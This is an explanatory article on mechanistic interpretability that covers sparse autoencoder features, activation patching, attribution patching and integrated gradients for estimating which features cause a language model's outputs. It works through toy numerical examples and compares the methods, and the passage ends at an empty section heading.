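# Finding the Sparse Features That Cause a Model's Behaviour: Attribution by Linear Approximation and Integrated Gradients

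## What sparse features are and what it means for one to cause an output

Language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain those predictions from the computations inside the network, often by finding circuits. A circuit is a small subgraph of the network's computation that the researchers who propose it believe produces one behaviour. The nodes of early circuits were mostly large parts of the network, which tend to serve many purposes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used much smaller nodes called sparse features, which are directions in the network's internal activations. Only a few of these features are active on any one input. They estimated each feature's causal effect on a chosen output and kept the features with the largest effects. Other researchers build similar graphs from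 transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate the computation of one layer.

The models in question are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding. At every token position, the model then keeps a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at a single position. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared channel, because whatever an early layer adds can reach any later layer directly. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function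 turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. An activation is any vector or single number that the model computes along the way.

### Rewriting an activation as a sum of features

Many neurons, the single coordinates of an activation vector, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them hard to use as units of explanation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, imagine a neuron that reacts to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and point out how hard it would be to label coherently. One proposed cause is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. In superposition, a network represents more properties than it has coordinates by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does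 limited damage as long as few properties are present at once. If this explanation is right, the useful units are directions that involve many neurons, and researchers have to search for them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this search. It takes an activation x, a vector of d numbers, and rewrites it as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, a fixed direction of length one. fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation on this input, which is never negative and is exactly zero for most features. The vector b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues computed the feature activations for their smaller model with one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They trained the SAEs on about two billion tokens of ordinary text to minimise the reconstruction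 error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty makes the code sparse because a feature is only worth activating if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset its penalty. The training uses no labels, and people work out afterwards what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is active. For example, one feature in the model Gemma-2-2B is active throughout noun phrases whose main noun is plural, but not on a singular noun inside such a phrase.

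The error term ε(x) is too large to leave out. In Pythia-70M, the smaller of the two models that Marks and colleagues studied, the SAEs explain between 83 and 99 percent of the variance of the activations, depending on the layer and sublayer. But when the researchers replaced the residual stream after a single layer with its reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose by as much as 0.58. A circuit made of features alone would therefore describe a noticeably worse model than the real one. Marks and colleagues kept ε(x) in the graph as a separate error node. With the error included, the right-hand side of the equation equals x exactly, so substituting it for x doesn't change the model's outputs. Researchers can then treat each fᵢ and each ε as a variable to set by hand, although an error node is a whole vector with no interpretation.

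People rated features as more readable than neurons when Marks and colleagues asked them to score both from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons of Pythia-70M averaged 32.6, and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. Among the thirty units with the largest estimated effects on one grammatical task, the averages were 30.2 for neurons and 62.3 for features. The raters were machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so a random sample of people would probably have disagreed more.

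Features have been preferred to neurons because they are easier to read and because circuits made of neurons seemed to need far more nodes. Newer evidence has weakened the second reason. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, observed that earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output. They instead used the hidden units inside the MLP, before its final matrix mixes them, and obtained circuits about a hundred times smaller. When they also changed the attribution method, the neuron circuits were about as sparse as circuits of SAE features. Neurons also have no error term. The preference for features now rests mainly on how well people can interpret them, and Shi and colleagues urge some caution about that too. They cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close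 to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### The metric, the two inputs and the indirect effect

To ask what causes an output, one first has to reduce the output to a single number, the metric m. Take the input "The teacher". A competent model should continue with "is" rather than "are", and a suitable metric is

m(x) = log P("are" | x) − log P("is" | x)

The metric is negative when the model favours "is" and positive when it favours "are". The softmax divides all probabilities by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction, so m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends metrics like this one, which are roughly linear in the logits, on the grounds that most effects of interventions add up in logit space, while raw probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

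The method also needs a second input for contrast. "The teacher" is the clean input, the one under study, and "The teachers" is the patch input, which differs from it only in grammatical number. Now let a be any node in the model's computation, such as the activation of one feature at the position of the noun. Its indirect effect is

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

where "do" means that the researcher overwrites the node's value. The recipe takes three runs. Run the model on "The teachers" and store the value of a. Run it on "The teacher" and record the metric. Then run it on "The teacher" again, replace a with the stored value when the computation reaches it, let everything after that point recompute, and record the metric a second time. The difference between the two metrics is the indirect effect, and the procedure goes by the name of activation patching.

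Some invented numbers may help. Suppose that after "The teacher" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.02, so that m = log(0.1) ≈ −2.30. Suppose also that a feature for plural nouns has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers". Patching it adds 4vᵢ to the activation vector and changes nothing else at that point. If the probabilities then move to 0.15 and 0.05, the metric becomes log(1/3) ≈ −1.10 and the indirect effect is about +1.20. The model still favours "is", but this one feature has moved it a good way towards "are". (Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same feature would have a negative effect in their notation.)

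The indirect effect identifies the nodes that account for the difference in the model's output between the two inputs, so the choice of pair determines which causes can be found. A feature that marks the beginning of a sentence, or one that is active on any noun for a profession, will have nearly the same activation on both inputs. Patching it will have almost no effect, even though it may be essential to the prediction.

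One can also patch in the other direction, by running the model on the contrasting input and restoring a single node to its clean value. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes this version with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The two directions need not agree. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that they differ by an interaction term,

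m(x_clean) − m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_patch | do(a = a_clean)) + m(x_patch)

which measures how far the effect of a node depends on the state of the rest of the model. The term vanishes where the later layers act linearly, and it shrinks as the two inputs become more alike. For subject-verb agreement, where the inputs differ in a single word, rankings of attention heads by the two methods had a correlation of 0.996. On a harder task with less similar inputs, in which GPT-2 medium had to identify the recipient of an action, the correlation fell to 0.15. Agreement is thus a favourable case, at least for attention heads.

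Interactions can also hide nodes that matter. On the recipient task, GPT-2 small is known to have "backup" heads, which take over when other heads stop working. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the interaction term suppresses these heads' indirect effect, so ranking nodes individually misses them. A large indirect effect is therefore good evidence that a node matters for the pair in question, but a small one is weaker evidence that it does not.

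### Reading information and using it

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly studied activations with probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of the text from an activation. If a probe trained on the activations at the noun separates "teacher" from "teachers" almost without fail, then grammatical number is present in the activation in a readable form, but later layers may or may not use it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences such as "the boy with the keys", where the verb should agree with "boy". A probe might recover the number of "keys" just as easily, but a model that had learned English grammar would not use it to choose the verb.

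Researchers can settle the question by intervening, which means changing the activation and observing the output. In the broad sense, causal probing is any such test of whether a model uses the information in its activations, which includes activation patching on features. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly. In Canby and colleagues' usage, the researcher first trains a probe for a named property, then uses the probe to alter the activation so that it encodes, say, a plural subject, and feeds the altered activation back into the model. They tested several such methods on the language model BERT and found a trade-off between changing the targeted property thoroughly and leaving other properties alone. No method was reliable in every layer. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use the term for a method without a probe, which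 moves the activation along the gradient of the difference between two logits, such as those of "are" and "is".

Patching a feature also avoids the need to train a probe, because the SAE has already supplied the directions. The intervention is exact, since the researcher sets one coefficient to a known value. The remaining uncertainty is whether a label such as "plural noun" correctly describes what that coefficient tracks. A feature can have a clear description and still have no effect on the output, so SAEs do not remove the need for the causal test. They are trained to reconstruct activations, without reference to what the model does next, which is why Mueller and colleagues class them with correlational methods.

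### Ablation, when there is no matched input

For many behaviours, nobody can write a good patch input. For example, when a model guesses a person's profession from a paragraph of biography, it is unclear what the minimally different paragraph would be. The usual substitute is ablation, which replaces the node's value with a fixed one.

Zero ablation sets the node to 0, so the indirect effect becomes m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x). Marks and colleagues used it wherever they had single inputs instead of pairs. Zero is a questionable choice for most parts of a network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats the objection that the zero point is arbitrary, and warns that zeroing can push the model far outside its normal range of activations. The objection has less force for an SAE feature, because zero is the feature's value on most inputs and means that the feature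 is absent, but it applies in full to error nodes. Zero ablation can give a nonzero score only to features that are active on the input. In the invented example above, the plural-noun feature is already at zero on "The teacher", so ablating it changes nothing, even though patching in its value from "The teachers" had a large effect.

Mean ablation replaces the value with the node's average over a dataset, often with a separate average for each token position. This removes whatever varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant. Over a set of short sentences about people, half of them with plural subjects, it would erase whether the subject is singular or plural but keep the fact that the sentence is about a person. Mean ablation suits experiments that switch off large parts of a model at once, and Marks and colleagues used it to check faithfulness, the share of the model's performance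 that remains when only the circuit is left running. But the average may be a value the node never takes. In the same dataset, the plural-noun feature would be set to half strength, which matches neither a singular nor a plural subject. Resample ablation instead takes the value from another input drawn at random and averages the results over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that the two methods are quite different, since mean ablation averages the activations and resample ablation averages their effects, which can give different results in a nonlinear model. When a matched pair of inputs exists, using it is still better, because both values of the node then come from real inputs and the difference between them has a known source.

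### Why exact measurement is too slow

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every node on every input. This is practical when the nodes are large. Li and Subramani count 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in Gemma-2-2B, so patching each one takes 234 passes per input. Patching every feature is much less practical.

Pythia-70M has six layers and a residual stream of width 512. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 features per dimension, so each SAE has 64 × 512 = 32,768 features. They trained one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, and one for the embeddings. That makes 6 × 3 + 1 = 19 SAEs and 19 × 32,768 = 622,592 features. Each feature counts as a separate node at every token position, and each SAE adds an error node.

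Most of these nodes need no measurement. If a feature is inactive on both inputs, its clean and patch values are both zero, so its indirect effect is exactly zero. Based on the averages that Marks and colleagues report for each dictionary, about 1,864 features are active at a given token, or 0.3 percent of the total. A pair of inputs has at most about twice as many to score per token, because different features may be active on each input. Token positions before the altered word also need no measurement, because activations there depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so they are identical on both inputs. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", counting each word as one token, only the noun's position remains, with up to about 3,750 nodes including the error nodes.

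Running 3,750 forward passes for one pair is manageable on a model this small, but Marks and colleagues averaged effects over about 300 pairs for each grammatical structure, which brings the total to roughly 1.1 million. A longer input such as "The girl that the teacher sees" has five positions from the subject onwards and would need over five million. Gemma-2-2B has 78 dictionaries of 16,384 features, with around 100 active in each at a given token, so the same procedure would take more than 23 million passes through a model with over two billion parameters. Each of these totals is for a single behaviour, and the researchers wanted circuits for thousands, so they estimated the effects from gradients. The simplest method, attribution patching, estimates the effects of all nodes at once with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair.

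## Estimating every feature's effect from one gradient

Attribution patching predicts the metric that activation patching would record, without the extra run. With the input fixed at "The teacher", the metric is a function of one node's value a, where the model recomputes everything after the node. Activation patching evaluates this function at a_clean and a_patch and takes the difference. Attribution patching evaluates it only at a_clean, finds its slope there, and extrapolates linearly to a_patch.

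The straight line is a first-order Taylor expansion:

m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) ≈ m(x_clean) + ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

Here ∇ₐm is the gradient of the metric with respect to a, taken at a = a_clean. For a single number, such as a feature's activation, the gradient is an ordinary derivative and the dot means multiplication. For a vector, such as an error node, the gradient has one entry per coordinate, and the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Subtracting m(x_clean) from both sides leaves the indirect effect on the left and its estimate on the right:

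IE ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

Taylor's theorem also gives the terms that the estimate omits. If δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, the first omitted term is ½ δᵀHδ, which grows with the square of the size of δ. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) treats this term as the dominant part of the error.

In the invented example from the previous section, a feature for plural nouns went from 0 to 4 and the exact indirect effect was +1.20. If the metric's slope at 0 is 0.35 per unit of activation, the estimate is 0.35 × 4 = +1.40, which is 0.20 too high because the true curve flattens as the activation rises. A feature's estimate is zero if either its slope is zero or its activation is the same on both inputs, however large the other factor is.

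### Why three passes are enough

The first pass runs the model on the patch input and stores every activation. The second does the same on the clean input and also stores the metric. The third is a backward pass, the procedure normally used to compute gradients for training. It starts from the metric and works back to the embeddings, using the gradient at each layer to compute the gradient at the layer before, which gives a gradient for every activation. For each node, the estimated effect is the difference between the two stored activations multiplied by the gradient.

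The output has to be a single number because one backward pass gives the sensitivity of only one output to every node. Explaining a thousand separate outputs would take a thousand backward passes. A forward pass with one altered node, by contrast, gives that node's effect on every output.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so attribution patching takes about as much as four forward passes. In his example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much compute. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head across all positions together and only split up the ones that mattered. The saving is harder to dispute when the nodes are smaller. Kramár,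 Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

For the previous section's 300 pairs of inputs, attribution patching needs 600 forward passes and 300 backward passes instead of more than a million forward passes. These counts are the same for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B because they depend on the number of pairs, not the number of features, but each pass takes more compute in the larger model.

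### Earlier versions of the method

The expansion is older than its use on language models. Kramár and colleagues credit Figurnov and colleagues (2016), Molchanov and colleagues (2017) and Nanda with suggesting it. Nanda introduced the name and developed the idea while working at Anthropic. His main example was a pair of sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with Mary giving the bag.

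Nanda restored clean activations one at a time in a run on the altered sentence, so he took the gradient there. Marks and colleagues took it on the clean input because they inserted patch values into a clean run. The formula works equally well in either direction, but the two estimates can differ because the gradients are taken at opposite ends of the step, with the rest of the model in a different state at each end.

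Nanda recommended the method for generating hypotheses. A researcher would take the nodes with the largest estimates and check only those with activation patching. Overestimates do little harm because patching reveals them, but the researcher never checks a node whose estimate is wrongly close to zero. Kramár and colleagues follow the same plan and call the second step verification.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the method from nodes to edges, the connections through which one component feeds a later one. A component's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so the metric has the same gradient with respect to each edge as with respect to the sum. One backward pass therefore gives the gradients for the edges too. Syed and colleagues kept the highest-scoring edges and compared them with circuits other researchers had already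 found for three tasks. On two of the three, their method outperformed ACDC, an earlier algorithm that tests edges by activation patching.

They also pointed out that the estimate fails completely for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the metric ACDC's developers had recommended. This divergence measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Attribution patching would therefore give every node a score of exactly zero. A difference of two log probabilities avoids the problem because patches can move it both up and down.

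### The gradient of a feature

An ordinary backward pass gives gradients for the model's own activations, and features are not among them. The chain rule supplies the missing step. In the SAE's decomposition of an activation x, raising fᵢ by a small amount h moves x by h in the direction vᵢ, and the metric changes by h times the dot product of its gradient with vᵢ. For a feature and an error node respectively, this gives

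∇_{fᵢ} m = ∇ₓm · vᵢ  and  ∇_ε m = ∇ₓm

Take an activation with only two coordinates, and suppose that the metric's gradient there is (0.5, −1). A feature for singular nouns has the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Its gradient is

0.5 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = −0.5

Suppose the feature has activation 2 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers". The change is −2, so the estimated indirect effect is −0.5 × −2 = +1. Removing the feature should therefore move the model towards "are" by about one unit. The sign is as expected for a feature that marks a singular subject.

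The same formula applies to features that are inactive on the clean input. The ReLU that computes feature activations has zero gradient when its input is negative, but this doesn't affect the estimate, because the ReLU comes before fᵢ and the estimate only concerns what happens after fᵢ. Turning an inactive feature on by hand moves x along vᵢ, just as it would for an active one. The plural-noun feature can therefore get a large score on "The teacher" even though its activation there is zero.

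An error node gets a single score for its whole vector. If the error changes from (0.8, −0.6) to (1.0, −0.7), the change is (0.2, −0.1), and its dot product with the gradient (0.5, −1) gives a score of +0.2. The changes contributed by the SAE features and the error add up to the change in the activation vector, so their scores add up to the vector's score. The error node's score is therefore the part of the activation's estimated effect that the features don't account for.

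### Splicing the features into the model

The two chain-rule formulas would be enough to score every node from a run of the unmodified model. Marks and colleagues mention this option, but they instead make the features part of the model's computation, so that PyTorch, the library that runs the model, computes the features' gradients automatically. This probably makes the later steps easier to program, since the edges of the graph require gradients of one node with respect to another.

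During the forward pass, they replace each activation x for which they have an SAE with

x ← Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

The forward pass computes the same values as before, but the record of operations that PyTorch follows backwards to compute gradients now includes every fᵢ and ε.

Done in the obvious way, this gives every feature a gradient of zero. The obvious way to get the error is to run the SAE, obtain its reconstruction x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b, and subtract it from the original activation. Let x_u be the copy of the activation before the SAE (upstream) and x_d the copy that the rest of the model receives (downstream). Then

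x_d = x̂ + ε = x̂ + (x_u − x̂)

and x̂ cancels. Any increase in a feature raises x̂ and lowers the error by exactly the same amount, so x_d stays where it was and so does the metric.

Using the numbers from the last example, let x_u = (2, 1), and let the SAE have only one feature, with activation 2 and no constant term. The reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves an error of (0.8, −0.6). If the feature's activation rises to 2.1, the reconstruction becomes (1.26, 1.68) and the recomputed error is (0.74, −0.68), so the two still sum to (2, 1).

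Marks and colleagues fix this by applying a stop gradient to the error, which treats it as a constant during the backward pass without changing its value. With the error held at (0.8, −0.6), raising the feature to 2.1 gives x_d = (2.06, 1.08), and the metric changes by 0.5 × 0.06 − 1 × 0.08 = −0.05. Dividing by the increase of 0.1 gives −0.5, which matches the gradient from the chain-rule formula. The definition of an indirect effect also requires holding the error constant, because the error is a separate node and an intervention on a feature should leave the other nodes in the same vector at their clean values.

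The stop gradient creates a second problem: earlier layers would receive the wrong gradient. The activation x_u affects the rest of the model through both the features and the error, but the stop gradient blocks the backward pass through the error. Earlier layers would then receive only the part of the gradient that passes through the SAE. Suppose that the toy SAE computes its feature activation as 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second, which gives the correct value of 2 for the vector (2, 1). The gradient at x_u would be −0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.3, −0.4), but the correct value is (0.5, −1), so even the sign of the first coordinate would be wrong. A gradient passes through several SAEs before it reaches the first layer of Pythia-70M, and each one would distort it again.

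Their second fix is a pass-through gradient. When the backward pass reaches the SAE, they discard the gradient it computed for x_u and copy in the one for x_d:

∇_{x_u} m ← ∇_{x_d} m

The copy is exact because x_u and x_d are the same vector, so any change in x_u produces an equal change in x_d. Layers before the SAE then receive the same gradients as in the original model. An early feature's score therefore covers all the downstream effects of changing that feature, including those that pass through the error nodes of later layers.

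### A single input instead of a pair

For behaviours without a matched patch input, zero takes the place of a_patch and the formula becomes

IE ≈ ∇ₐm · (0 − a) = −∇ₐm · a

or minus the gradient times the activation. This version needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, because there is no second input to run. Marks and colleagues used it for a classifier that reads biographies and for behaviours that they found by clustering ordinary text.

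A feature that supports the correct next word gets a negative score, because the score estimates how the metric would change if the feature were removed. For example, if the metric is the log probability of the correct word, a feature with activation 3 and gradient 0.4 has a score of −1.2, meaning that removing it would lower the log probability by an estimated 1.2.

The paired version estimates the effect of what differs between two inputs, while the single-input version estimates how much the metric depends on a node being active at all. For example, suppose a feature for professions has activation 2 on both "The teacher" and "The teachers" and a gradient of −0.5. It scores zero for the pair but +1 on the single input. The singular-noun feature in the worked example scores +1 in both versions only because its patch value is zero.

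A single-input circuit will therefore tend to include general features that a well-chosen pair of inputs would cancel out, such as features for the topic or language of the text. These are a distraction when the aim is to explain why the model chose a singular verb, but someone checking what a classifier relies on may want to see all of them.

### What the estimate assumes

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, assign each node i a variable tᵢ that moves the node from its clean value at tᵢ = 0 to its patch value at tᵢ = 1. F(t) is the metric as a function of all these variables. Activation patching sets one tᵢ to 1, leaves the others at 0, and measures the change in F. Attribution patching estimates this change with the partial derivative of F with respect to tᵢ at t = 0.

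Estimating an effect from the gradient assumes that the metric is nearly linear between the clean and patched values, because the gradient only describes the metric's behaviour near the clean value. Nanda expects the approximation to hold because a good pair of inputs differs in one detail, so patching a single activation should be a small change. The change must be small relative to the rest of the residual stream, because the model rescales the stream before each layer uses it. Patching a single feature should meet this condition, since each feature is only one term in a large sum. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most features and error nodes, with the earliest layers as the main exception. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that Sharkey and colleagues listed the adequacy of the approximation as an open problem in 2025.

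The single-input version needs the linear approximation to hold over a larger change in activation than a close pair does, because it takes each feature from its current activation, however large, to zero, while a matched input may change the same feature only slightly.

Both the exact effect and the estimate also describe changing one node while leaving the others as they were. A circuit is a set of nodes, and their individual effects need not add up to the effect of the set. Nanda gives the example of a circuit that works if either of two components is active, so removing one does nothing but removing both breaks it. Better estimates of individual effects would not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues caution that even low error across all the individual effects does not guarantee that a circuit chosen from them will be faithful.

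Adding scores across layers causes a separate problem, double counting, even in a perfectly linear model. Scores can be added within one layer, as Nanda notes, but an early node has part of its effect by changing later nodes, whose scores include that same effect. The residual stream is the extreme case. All the information that later layers receive about the input passes through it, so patching the whole stream after layer 2, at every position, reproduces the run on the patch input. The scores of all its features and errors at that point therefore add up to an estimate of the entire difference between the two metrics. The scores after layer 3 add up to a second estimate of the same difference, so adding the two sums would count it twice. A score is best read as the predicted result of one particular intervention, not as a fixed share of a total.

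## Averaging the gradient along the path between two activations

Attribution patching applies the slope at the clean value to the whole step. In the invented example, the metric's slope was 0.35 per unit when the plural-noun feature was at 0, but patching the feature to 4 raised the metric by only 1.20, an average of 0.30 per unit. Using this average slope would have made the estimate exact. Integrated gradients approximates it by averaging the gradient at several points between the clean and patched values.

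The two slopes can differ much more than this. Suppose a feature raises the metric until its activation reaches 1 and has no further effect beyond that, so m(a) = min(a, 1). If the clean value is 3 and the patch value is 0, the metric falls from 1 to 0 and the true indirect effect is −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives the feature a score of 0 and a researcher would leave it out of the circuit. This problem is called saturation. In the other direction, from 0 to 3, the slope at the start is 1, so the estimate is +3, three times the true effect.

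### Integrated gradients for pixels and words

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. They compare the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information. For images they used a black image, and for text they set the word embeddings to zero. If F is the network's output, the score of input i is

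IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average of the gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the change in the input.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose this formula for its mathematical properties because they could not find an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. One property they required is sensitivity, which means that if the input and the baseline differ in a single variable and produce different outputs, that variable must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this test, and their counterexample is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1). Some earlier methods avoided flat regions by replacing gradients with differences over large steps, but these methods could give different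 scores for two networks that compute the same function.

Integrated gradients also satisfies an axiom called completeness, which requires the scores of all the inputs to add up to F(x) − F(x′). (The completeness of a circuit is a different idea, concerning how much of a behaviour the circuit covers.) The proof reduces the problem to a function of one variable. Let

g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

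g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 equals g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives one integrated gradient for each input, so

F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ

Completeness still holds when ReLUs put kinks in F, as long as F is continuous and the line between the two activations crosses the kinks only at isolated points. Completeness implies sensitivity, because when the activations differ in only one variable, that variable's score must equal the whole difference in F.

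The proof also holds for curved paths. Any smooth path from x′ to x gives scores with the same total, but it may divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is the smaller of the two, so it gets the entire change of 1. If x₁ rises first and x₂ afterwards, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ starts to rise, so x₂ gets the entire change. Averaging over the two possible orders, as the Shapley–Shubik method from economics does, gives each variable 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

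They justified the straight line by arguing that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable variables with equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they characterise the method with other sets of axioms. Completeness alone therefore does not determine how to divide an effect among several causes, which matters when the variables are features.

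### Ten steps for an internal node

Marks and colleagues apply the idea to a node inside the model, with the clean and patch activations as the two ends of the path:

IE ≈ (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

For each α, the gradient is taken at a = α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch. They use N = 10, with α taking the values 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9, so the points start at the patch value and stop one step short of the clean value. The rest of the input stays clean, and the model recomputes everything after the node at each step. For an input without a partner, a_patch is zero.

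In the saturating example, the ten points are a = 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and so on up to 2.7. The slope is 1 at the first four and 0 at the other six, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is

0.4 × (0 − 3) = −1.2

This is 20 percent too large, but far better than zero. The error comes from using a finite number of points. With a hundred points the estimate is −1.02, and in the limit it is 1/3 × (−3) = −1, because a third of the path lies below the kink. If the ten points included the clean end instead of the patch end, only three would have a slope of 1 and the estimate would be −0.9.

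Ten steps is fewer than the original method used. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps brought the sum within 5 percent of the integral. Matched inputs probably need fewer steps because their activations are closer together than an image and the black image it is compared with. This reason is weaker for single inputs, where the path runs all the way to zero.

The factor 1/N turns the sum into an average. An early version of the paper by Marks and colleagues omits it. The formula as printed there would make every score ten times too large. The ranking of the features would stay the same, but many more would pass a fixed threshold.

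### Moving one feature or a whole layer

When a single feature moves and everything else before or beside it stays clean, the integral equals the exact indirect effect. This follows from the proof above with only one variable, since integrating the metric's slope from a_clean to a_patch gives the metric at a_patch minus the metric at a_clean. One forward pass with the feature patched gives the same result, so integrating along a separate path for each feature would be a slow way to do activation patching.

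The method saves computation by moving all the features of a layer at once and computing a gradient for each. The scores therefore divide the effect of changing the whole layer among its features, and may differ from the effects of changing each feature alone. Two toy metrics show how large the difference can be. In both, two features of the same layer have clean values (1, 1) and patch values (0, 0).

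If m = f₁ · f₂ and both features are 1 on the clean input, the metric is also 1. Removing either feature brings it to 0, so each has an indirect effect of −1. On the joint path, both features equal the same value t, which runs between 0 and 1. The slope with respect to f₁ is f₂ = t, which averages 1/2 along the path. Each feature therefore gets a score of −0.5.

If m = min(f₁ + f₂, 1), either feature alone keeps the metric at 1, so removing just one has an indirect effect of 0. On the joint path the sum is 2t, which is below 1 for half of the path. The gradient with respect to each feature is 1 on that half and 0 on the other, so both features again score −0.5.

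| Metric | Exact effect of each feature alone | Attribution patching, each feature | Joint path, each feature | Exact effect of changing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ · f₂ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| min(f₁ + f₂, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Attribution patching gives the exact individual effects in both cases, and integrated gradients on a joint path does so in neither. The joint scores may still be more useful for choosing a circuit. The second metric is the case Nanda warned about, in which either of two components can do the job. A researcher relying on individual effects would miss both features, but the joint scores would reveal them. However, the joint path understates features that only work in combination. If m is the product of twelve features that all go from 1 to 0, each has an individual effect of −1 but a joint score of only −1/12, so a researcher who kept only features with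 scores above 0.1 in size would discard all twelve.

Marks and colleagues give the formula for one node and add that nodes which do not depend on each other can be processed in parallel, but they do not say whether those nodes share a path. The best evidence comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which compares this procedure with its own. It describes Marks and colleagues as going through the sublayers one at a time and running N forward passes for each. N passes are enough only if all the features of a sublayer move together, so the published scores were almost certainly computed that way.

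On a joint path, the error node moves along with the features. The activation vector x is the sum of the feature terms and the error, so moving them all in proportion moves x in a straight line from x_clean to x_patch. The calculation then needs only the average gradient of the metric with respect to x along that line. Each feature's attribution is the dot product of this average gradient with vᵢ, multiplied by the change in fᵢ.

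Completeness now holds for the sublayer. The scores of its features and errors, summed over all token positions, equal the effect of patching the entire sublayer, apart from the inaccuracy of using only ten steps. For the residual stream after any layer, this effect is the difference between the metrics on the patch and clean inputs, which attribution patching could only estimate. Researchers can compare the sum of the scores with this difference to check whether ten steps are enough, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for inputs. The check does not show whether individual scores match individual effects, since the scores passed it in both toy examples.

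Features in different layers never share a path. If two redundant features are in different layers and the earlier one does not influence the later one, each moves while the other stays at its clean value, so both score close to zero. Joint paths therefore reveal features that substitute for each other within a layer, but not backup features that take over in a later layer.

### Why the cost grows with depth

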